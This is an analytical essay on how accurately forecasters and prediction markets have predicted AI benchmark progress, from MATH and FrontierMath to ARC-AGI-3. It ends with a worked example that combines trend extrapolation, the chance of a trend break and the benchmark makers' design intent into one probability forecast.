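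ARC-AGI-3 shows that scores on a benchmark can rise from below 1% to above 50% in under six months, even when its makers designed it to resist current methods and there is almost no progress in the first two months. It doesn't show how often a gap of this size closes within nine months, because it is only one benchmark, and people discuss it partly because its scores rose so quickly. The scores also don't show how much of the rise came from general ability, because each new model also had different training data and sometimes a different prompt or harness.

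Many models still scored near the bottom after Astra's result. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A forecasting question about the best score was settled in September, but the same question about a typical new model could still have had the opposite answer in November.

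## How accurate forecasters have been

Besides extending a fitted curve, forecasters can allow for unreleased models, faults in a test and companies' reasons for publishing or withholding a score. Whether these adjustments improve forecasts is a separate question from how accurate the curves have been.

The fullest evidence comes from a survey about 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

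| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer, for example by adding page numbers to a document. The other four tests appeared earlier.

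The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off, at 20 points (1.0 logits) too low. The OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high, but these errors are about the same size in logits (0.6 and 0.5).

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks a stronger model might have scored higher. Most of OSWorld's tasks were changed in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error.

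### The reasons respondents gave

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that many of them hadn't extended the existing trend and had instead written that the benchmark was hard, without explaining how its difficulty led to their number. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. Most respondents gave no reasons, so Epoch AI's explanation of why the forecasts were wrong is partly a guess.

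The starting score was also out of date. The survey gave 35% as the record on Cybench, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a rise of 1.1 logits over the year. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, removing almost half of the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models and that companies worked hard to raise this particular score. Others said scores usually climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. This argument was weak for a score of 72%, which is already past the steepest part of the curve.

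The starting score was a problem here too. Binksmith and his co-authors didn't accept o3's 71.7%, because OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts and the survey's rules allowed only one. The accepted record at the end of December was about 62%. Someone who expected a rise from 71.7% to 88% expected a gain of 1.1 logits. The same gain from 62% would have given about 83%, close to the actual 80.9%. Some respondents still reasoned from 55%, because the organisers had updated the reference numbers several weeks after the survey opened.

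Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified, because earlier analyses had put the share of tasks with errors at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks, so faulty tasks may have mattered more than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI also found that all the models it had ever run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the tasks, and a single model would have had to solve more than that to meet the median forecast.

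The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario had the top SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%.

Respondents disagreed about what OSWorld required. Those with high forecasts thought it posed engineering problems that developers would solve with enough time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought models would need to understand images of the screen, which language models did badly. This weakness was real, but a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. A known weakness supports a low forecast only if models can't pass the test some other way.

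### Two groups behind one accurate median

The median FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the outcome. However, it combines people who forecast before o3 with people who forecast after it, so its accuracy may not show that forecasters can predict whether a large gap will close.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was around 30 points below the final result, which puts it at about 11%. The median forecast made afterward was around 10 points above the result, or about 51%. Roughly a third of the ranked respondents forecast before the announcement. The two groups' errors offset each other in the combined figure.

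Only the earlier group started from a score near zero, and it badly underestimated progress. Within weeks, o3's reported score of 24% had passed the group's median forecast for the end of the following year. The later group started from 24%, and its forecasts were slightly too high.

Epoch AI's analysis was also an overreaction. In May 2025 it predicted that the best score would end the year clearly above 50%, and it described even 75% as reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate work might solve three-quarters of the test. But these levels didn't separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because models could guess some answers from an informal argument.

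The later group's starting score of 24% was also OpenAI's own figure. In Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, o3 scored at most about 18.7%.

Traders on Manifold made the same kind of error in the market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, which used the survey's question. They gave a 59% chance that the best score would be at least 50% and a 12% chance that it would be between 40% and 45%, where it ended up. The market had 14 traders and its odds are undated, so it is weak evidence on its own.

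### The miss on MATH

A much earlier forecast was wrong in the other direction. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned it in 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each question offered $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt's research group had created MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts from a forecasting contest for 30 June 2022 with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, but the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower.

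Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% in a result published on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. It would still have been a poor forecast, because it gave almost no probability to a jump that was about to happen.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought this could explain his miss on MMLU but not his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by the group Samotsvety, which could enter any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% on MATH was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

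Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. At least one had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond current models, and Steinhardt had thought the crowd's forecasts were aggressive. A reader of his analysis pointed out that the best score on the language test LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. One such case isn't enough to estimate a base rate, but it was a reason to forecast a wider range of scores.

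Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the MMLU score at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated beforehand that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

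Steinhardt made his forecast for MATH partly by listing possible sources of improvement and estimating how much each might add. Most of these improvements happened. He forgot that the next models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and he didn't allow for a new model being worse than the old one in some respect. But the MATH record was already about 50% when he made this forecast, so its success doesn't show that the same method would have worked from 7%.

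### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people made forecasts between June and October of that year. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of accuracy.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what later happened in AI:

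| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 record on MATH was only 55%, even though Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks that they missed this result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that the experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about it.

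Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of extending the current trend or predicting no change. Using a group's median forecast improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, so these results are weak evidence that a trend line beats human judgement on a benchmark where scores are still near zero.

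The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from a general habit of underrating new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

### A forecast that failed within weeks

The institute also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a continually updated set of competitive programming problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, had reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools.

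In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

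The evidence is limited because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 12% to 62%, so its success rate on similar problems could be close to the forecast of 14%. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems between them.

The panel's median was still wrong on the question asked. According to the institute, the result can't fall below 33% even if models do worse on later sets. A forecaster should expect a higher answer when a question takes the best score across several small sets, because a lucky score on one set is enough to raise it.

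### Forecasts for 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the best 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

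A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At the rate METR found for the 50% horizon since 2019, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.7 by then, and at the faster rate since 2024 it would grow to 11. The panel's medians were close to the slower long-run pace. Respondents may have expected the recent acceleration to fade, or may have relied on the older trend. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so many respondents answered without knowing its score.

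Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, also seems to have set her time-horizon forecast for 2026 too low. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon, but by early March that already seemed clearly too conservative, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, company revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its forecasts cover all of 2026, so nobody can score them fully until the year ends.

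### Contests and small markets

Forecasts about the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest were either too high or about right. The winner scored 24.03%. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open gave a 54% chance to the correct range of 20% to 30%, a 28% chance to the next range up, and a 13% chance to scores between 15% and 20%. But only 17 people took part, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions. The question also stayed open until early November, when entrants had been submitting systems for months and the public leaderboard showed how they were doing.

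Metaculus asked about that leaderboard in *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025). When forecasting closed on 1 August, the median forecast for the highest score at the end of that month was 24%, with the middle half of the probability between 22% and 26.7%. The median was almost the same as the final winning score, but the leaderboard and the final scoring used different tasks, so this doesn't show that the forecast was right.

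Traders on Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* were further off. At an unknown date before the result, they expected a winning score of 41.5% and gave the correct range only a 23% chance. When ARC Prize announced the results, the best verified commercial model had scored 37.6%, close to what the traders expected. Some traders may have been forecasting general AI progress rather than what contest entrants could do on limited hardware. On a related Manifold market, one trader asked another what commercial models had to do with the question.

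Their prices were also inconsistent. The chances for the ranges at or above 50% added up to about 25%, but the related market on a winning score of at least 50% stood at 16%. In a busy market, traders would have bought one and sold the other until the prices agreed.

The ARC-AGI-3 market behind the 52% forecast was just as thin. By 17 June 2026, 26 people had traded on whether a model would reach 50% before 2027. Prices change only when somebody trades, so some of the odds may already have been old by then, and Manifold doesn't date them individually. The 15% chance it showed of a model reaching 50% before 1 July was probably stale, because that deadline was two weeks away and the best verified score was 1.5%.

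GPT-6 Astra crossed 50% on 3 September. One event can hardly show whether the 52% forecast was good or bad, because the forecast was so close to even odds. The forecast was close to what a trend line in logits implied at the start of June.

The companion market on whether a model would match the human baseline in 2026 was more clearly wrong. It had 75 traders and stood at 16% around the start of May. On Manifold, one trader put the chance below 1%. Another expected models to finish most of the games by the end of the year but to score only 4% to 25% because they would waste many moves. ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November. If the market's creator accepts that score, a 16% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

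When Gemini 3 Deep Think jumped to 84.6% in February 2026, a bot trading on Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cut its bet against 90% but kept part of it. The bot still relied on the test's design, reasoning that the makers had designed the remaining problems to resist pattern-matching. The market stood at 20% at the time.

### Do errors lean one way, and do they grow with the gap?

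The table below puts the clearest cases in order of their error in logits.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast | Outcome | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | 1.7 too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | about 7% | 14% | at least 33% | at least 1.1 too low |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 too low |
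| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 too high |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | about 51% | 40.7% | 0.4 too high |

The three forecasts with starting scores below 10% had the largest errors, and all three were too low. The two forecasts that were too high both came after o3's announcement had raised the apparent starting score. This suggests that forecasters underestimate progress when scores are near zero and somewhat overestimate it after a jump.

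This pattern arises partly because a best score can rise but normally can't fall. If the MATH record had stayed at 6.9%, the forecast of 12.7% would have been only 0.7 logits too high. A forecaster who predicts a small rise from near zero can therefore be far too low but only slightly too high. One who predicted a large rise could be far too high, but few people in these surveys predicted one from a score below 10%.

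The table probably overstates forecasters' tendency to underestimate progress because of which cases it includes. Steinhardt's MATH forecast became well known because the result was so surprising, and organisers tend to ask about benchmarks where they expect progress. Errors may still really be larger when the gap is large.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey showed no clear tendency to guess too low or too high. Four of the five median forecasts were too low, but two of those were off by very little. If each median were equally likely to be too low or too high, at least four of the five would miss in the same direction 38% of the time.

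### Who answered, and how much the answers share

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group with such expectations should forecast more accurately in a year of fast progress than in a slow one, so its accuracy in 2025 is weak evidence about how it would do in another year.

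Still, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who had a small and statistically insignificant advantage. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, which helped on some tests and hurt on others. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who chose to share their results placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, but overestimating SWE-bench Verified hurt one of their scores most, and overestimating RE-Bench hurt the other two most.

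Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained it. The share was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 70% on Cybench. The overall figure is limited evidence of good calibration because the ranges concern only five outcomes. If a single company had released a much stronger model in December, hundreds of ranges could have missed at once.

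The same people were well calibrated on benchmark scores in 2025 but much less accurate about AI companies' revenue that year. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it.

The five benchmark outcomes weren't independent either. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. All five also depended on whether reasoning models would keep improving during 2025. More respondents would make the median steadier, but only forecasts covering more years and more varied tests can show whether forecasters are generally accurate or this group's expectations happened to match 2025's results.

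## Combining trend, possible break and design intent in one forecast

Suppose that on 1 May 2026 a forecaster had to say whether a verified ARC-AGI-3 score would reach 50% by 31 December. The test was five weeks old and the best score was 0.50%. A formula can combine the trend, the chance of a break and the test makers' claims about their design. Most of the inputs below are illustrative judgements, so the forecaster needs to know which ones affect the forecast most.

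### What would count

The Manifold question about 50% resolves using ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* specified that official scores must use the same short prompt for every model, with no harness and no tools. It acknowledged that a model might still use tools on its developer's servers, where ARC Prize can't see them.

The harness ban ruled out an approach that had just worked on the previous test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a verified 72.9% in February for a solver that generated many candidate answers and then judged between them, compared with 54.2% for the next-best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro. Under the April rules, a model using a harness like that could not have received an official ARC-AGI-3 score.

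A forecaster who also allowed for a delay like the 30 days in ARC Prize's later testing policy would have treated the end of November as the last safe release date.

### How many releases to expect

OpenAI had released at least four successors to GPT-5 in under nine months, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 since February. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a stronger model every two or three months, they would release about seven to ten in total by the end of November.

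If each of eight releases had an independent 5% chance of reaching a score of 50%, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 34%. But the companies share methods, so the releases aren't independent and that figure is unreliable.

The count is more useful for calculating how large each step must be. Going from 0.5% to 50% takes 5.3 logits. If four of the eight releases set records, each record must add 1.3 logits on average. On ARC-AGI-2, Land's result added only 0.8 and the Gemini 3 Deep Think result that followed it added only 0.7, but o3's reported score on FrontierMath added 2.8.

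### A base rate from comparable tests

Forecasters call an estimate from comparable cases the outside view, and an estimate from the details of the case itself the inside view. For the outside view, the forecaster can count how many deliberately hard tests had an AI score above 50% within nine months of launch, the time between ARC-AGI-3's launch and the deadline.

The top score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 50% just in time, but those on ARC-AGI-1, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (without tools) did not. FrontierMath Tier 4 is hard to classify because the date its top score passed 50% is unclear. Without it, the base rate is one in four, or 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 81%. Accepting xAI's 50.7% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam would double the base rate to 50%.

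The price on a related Manifold market implied a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline. Any model that did so would also have passed a score of 50%, so for a forecaster who accepted that price, 16% was a rough lower limit on the chance of passing 50%.

### If the trend holds

In the trend case, general ability keeps rising by 15.5 ECI points a year. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI-1, that adds 0.27 logits a month, which would bring the score to about 4% by the end of December. With an error of 1 logit in the starting score and 20% in the pace, the crossing-probability formula gives a 0.2% chance of reaching 50%.

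ARC-AGI-3 scores could rise more steeply because of the benchmark's scoring rules. If they rose by 0.58 logits a month, as ARC-AGI-2 scores had, the expected score would be 34% and the chance of crossing the threshold would be 32%. Giving this steeper case a one-third weight makes the overall chance about 11%, rounded to 10% in the example.

### If the trend breaks

Possible breaks include a new training method, better memory inside the models and practice on similar games. Let q be the chance that one happens before the deadline.

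As a starting point, Lindy's law gives an 8% chance of a break in general progress within eight months if the trend began in 2019, and 30% if it began in October 2024. This forecast uses 20%, along with a separate 40% chance of a break specific to this kind of test. The chance of at least one break is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.5. The 40% is the least supported number in the forecast, because no dataset records how often companies make changes that would cause such a break.

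A break doesn't guarantee a crossing, because it can be a slowdown, or a speed-up that is too late or too small. If four in five breaks are speed-ups, and three in four of those are early and large enough, the chance of a crossing after a break is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

The two cases combine as a weighted average:

P = (1 − q) × P(trend) + q × P(break)

P(trend) and P(break) are the crossing chances in each case. With q = 0.5, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 35%. The table varies these illustrative inputs:

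| Chance of a break (q) | P(trend) 0.02, P(break) 0.40 | P(trend) 0.10, P(break) 0.60 | P(trend) 0.30, P(break) 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 35% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 45% | 65% |

In the middle column, each 10-point change in q moves the forecast by 5 points. Reasonable people could easily have differed by 30 points about q, so a forecaster in May should not have been very confident either way.

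A simple way to combine the outside view, a base rate of 25%, with the inside view, the mixture's 35%, is to average them in log odds, which gives 30%. It is hard to choose better weights than equal ones when the base rate rests on only four cases. The two estimates are close, but this is less reassuring than it looks because both depend on ARC-AGI-2, which is the only success among the four cases and also the reason for taking a steep trend seriously.

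### Design intent as a likelihood ratio

The makers' intentions are evidence about whether a break will come. A likelihood ratio expresses how strong that evidence is. Let r be the probability of seeing a design like this if a break is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is coming. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a break by r, which gives a new chance:

q′ = qr/(1 − q + qr)

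Starting from q = 0.5 and leaving the crossing chances at 0.10 and 0.60:

| Likelihood ratio (r) | Chance of a break | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 18% |
| 0 | 0% | 10% |

The two sources of a break help explain what each ratio means. If the design blocked every break specific to this kind of test, only the 20% chance of a general break would remain, and the ratio would be about 0.25. Blocking half of the specific chance would give a ratio of about 0.5, and blocking a quarter of it would give about 0.7. Someone who uses 0.2 is therefore claiming that the design leaves almost no way to make fast progress on this test in particular.

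### Is a low ratio defensible?

In May there was a good case for a low ratio. AI systems had beaten two earlier ARC Prize tests, and ARC Prize had changed what seemed to have made that possible. The Decoder attributed much of the progress on those tests to scaffolding (harnesses), which the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard banned. To make practice on public tasks less useful, ARC Prize also went from about ten public tasks for each private one in ARC-AGI-2 to more than four hidden games for each public one in ARC-AGI-3. The hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones.

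The designers also tested whether two games were too alike. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they considered a pair suspect if one program could solve both games and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* had said that the new test "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, memory and the ability to find a goal. The makers had been right once before, as language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until companies trained them to reason.

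ARC Prize's analysis of failed runs, published on 1 May, was consistent with this. In those runs, models often learned what a key did without learning what it was for. A forecaster who thought fixing this would take a discovery as large as reasoning had little reason to expect one within eight months.

The April paper also gave reasons to doubt that the design would block most breaks. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique and was then built into OpenAI's o1. A harness ban can't exclude an idea once it is part of the model. The paper also said that the leaderboard would discount training aimed at the test "to the extent possible", but outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. And Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one game with a harness, which convinced ARC Prize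 that neither the format nor the model's perception was the obstacle.

Earlier tests weakly support a higher ratio. On two of the four tests in the base rate, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, scores rose much faster than general progress within nine months of launch. A ratio of 0.2 implies a 17% chance of a break on each such test, which gives a 12% chance of exactly two breaks in four. A ratio of 0.7 implies a 41% chance of a break on each, which gives a 35% chance of exactly two. The record therefore favours 0.7 by about three to one. But if ARC-AGI-2 was a steep test and had no break, only one of the four tests had a break, and the record hardly favours either ratio.

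These four cases also can't measure the ratio properly. That would require checking whether breaks were more common on tests that weren't designed to resist current methods. The comparison of 60 benchmarks included too few private test sets to help.

A ratio of about 0.7 is defensible because the makers' efforts probably blocked some routes, and 0.5 is not unreasonable. Justifying a ratio of 0.2 would require much more knowledge of what companies were training their models on than any outsider had. With a ratio of 0.7, the forecast for 1 May is 31%.

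### Counting the same difficulty twice

The score is near zero largely because the test was designed to defeat current models, so the score and the design are not independent reasons for pessimism. The formula already uses the 0.50% score as its starting point. A forecaster who also knows how ARC Prize built the test would expect a low launch score whether or not a break follows, so the score's own likelihood ratio is close to 1.

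The error grows when a forecaster splits the design into parts. One trader on Manifold listed five complaints about ARC-AGI-3: scoring by efficiency, allowing only a first attempt, banning harnesses, presenting contrived games as raw data and squaring the penalty. If a forecaster gives each complaint a ratio of 0.7 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 0.17, and the forecast falls from 31% to 17%. The five mild arguments then have the same effect as one extreme argument, although they mostly explain the same low score.

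The base rate has the same problem. All four tests behind it were designed to be hard for AI, so the 25% already includes the usual effect of that design. A forecaster who starts from 25% should lower it only for features that make ARC-AGI-3 harder for AI than those tests were.

### The updates of 9 and 24 July

On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. If the trend had held, the expected score by then was between 1% and 2%, depending on how steeply scores on the test rise with capability. The result was therefore much more likely if the trend had broken. An illustrative likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a break raises the probability of a break from 41% to 78%. A larger ratio would be hard to justify, because ARC Prize had rewritten the prompt in June and the gain from that change could happen only once.

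The crossing chances also change, because the score has less far to go. Applying the formula from 7.8%, with half the earlier starting error, gives about 0.30 if the ordinary trend resumes. Take 0.85 for the break case. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which raises the two chances to about 0.90 and 0.95. The table leaves the chance of a break unchanged after 9 July:

| Date | Best score | P(trend) | P(break) | Forecast starting with r = 0.7 | Forecast starting with r = 0.2 |
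|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 0.50% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 31% | 18% |
| 9 July | 7.8% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 73% | 58% |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 94% | 93% |

The disagreement about design intent changes the forecast by 13 percentage points in May and 1 point in late July. By then, the ordinary pace of progress was probably enough to close the gap, and the main risks were ones the formula doesn't include. Companies could hold back their next models, or ARC Prize could publish a score too late. Allowing 5% for such problems brings the forecast to about 90%.

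Five days later, OpenAI published evidence about one of the failures that ARC Prize had described in May. With OpenAI's two memory settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the paint-pouring game that Opus 4.7 had failed to work out. No frontier model on the leaderboard had finished more than one level. Models differ, so better memory might not have helped Opus 4.7, but by July it was possible to overcome what had looked like a missing ability in May without a new kind of model.

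### The same question for open systems under a cap

Suppose the 50% has to come from an entry in ARC Prize's own contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* bars internet access and requires open code, as the ARC-AGI-2 contest did. Entrants get nine hours on one graphics processor with 96 GB of memory, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), a paper on another entry, puts the number of hidden games at 110, which leaves less than five minutes a game.

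These limits, unlike the makers' aims, rule out GPT-6 Astra no matter how well it plays. Even if scores break from the trend, someone has to reproduce the gain with open software on that one processor before submissions close on 2 November.

In May, evidence on how quickly entrants could do that was mixed. Contest systems had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 before commercial language models did, but on ARC-AGI-2 they trailed them by 30 points. In the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the best small system scored 12.58% and the runner-up 6.71%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*.

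Suppose eligible systems have a 1% chance of crossing the threshold if the trend continues and a 10% chance after a break. With the chance of a break still at 41%, the forecast is about 5%. For the open question, even trusting the makers' design completely (a ratio of 0) would lower the forecast only to 10%.

Contest scores stayed far behind. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for work up to 30 June, to a Tufa Labs system that runs an open model with 27 billion parameters and plays by writing Python code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that this system scored 1.21 on the hidden games and that the paper's own later entry scored 16.53. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* reports a score of 0.20. The contest's best score may be higher than any of these, but by mid-November ARC Prize was listing 100% for an unrestricted model.

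The time limit probably explains part of the difference. The system that scored 16.53 had finished 143 of 183 levels on the public games in one 8.2-hour run, an average of about 20 minutes a game. The hidden set allows a quarter of that time per game, and its games may also be harder. Tufa Labs said its gains came from better base models and from letting the model use images as well as text, and that hand-made tools made results worse. If that is typical, contest scores will rise as open models improve, but later than the commercial record.

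Enforced limits therefore deserve a lot of weight when the deadline is near and less when it is distant. Traders seem to have understood this about the 85% grand prize on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2025, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* stood at 9%. In June 2026, a Manifold market on whether the same prize would be claimed before 2027 stood at 45%. Four teams passed 85% in the results announced that December.

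Who can waive a limit also matters. The contest's software blocks internet access and stops each run at the time limit, but by September ARC Prize had relaxed both the harness ban and the cost cap on its official leaderboard. Traders can also misread which limits a question includes. On Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, one trader bet before wondering whether the title covered any model or only contest entries with $50 of computing.

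### What a correct forecast proves

The original question resolved yes in September, when Astra scored 62.7%. The 31% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.48, and the 18% forecast has a score of 0.67. A 90% forecast made in May would have scored 0.01, which looks excellent.

Suppose that person assumed that AI always beats hard tests quickly. They would then also have given a 90% chance to AI scoring 50% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. None of these happened. Over all four questions, a constant forecast of 90% has an average Brier score of 0.61, and a constant forecast of 31% has 0.19. This shows why the ARC-AGI-3 result alone isn't enough to judge the two methods, though four hand-picked questions can't show which is better in general either.

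Later models also passed 50% without the Provider Adapter. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists Standard-harness scores of 81.17% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.31% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 65.12% for Gemini 4 Carbon. But a forecaster in May didn't have those scores, and an outcome can look inevitable afterwards even if the evidence allowed others.

Some of the pessimists' sensible reasons turned out to be wrong. ARC Prize says that before the launch it expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, and it meant the squared penalty to expose this. But with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once a frontier model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do.

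Anyone who reconstructs a May forecast in December already knows the answer, so they can easily choose a generous q without noticing. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down q, both crossing chances, and the likelihood ratio before the deadline. They can then check each one over many questions, including those where the score never moved.
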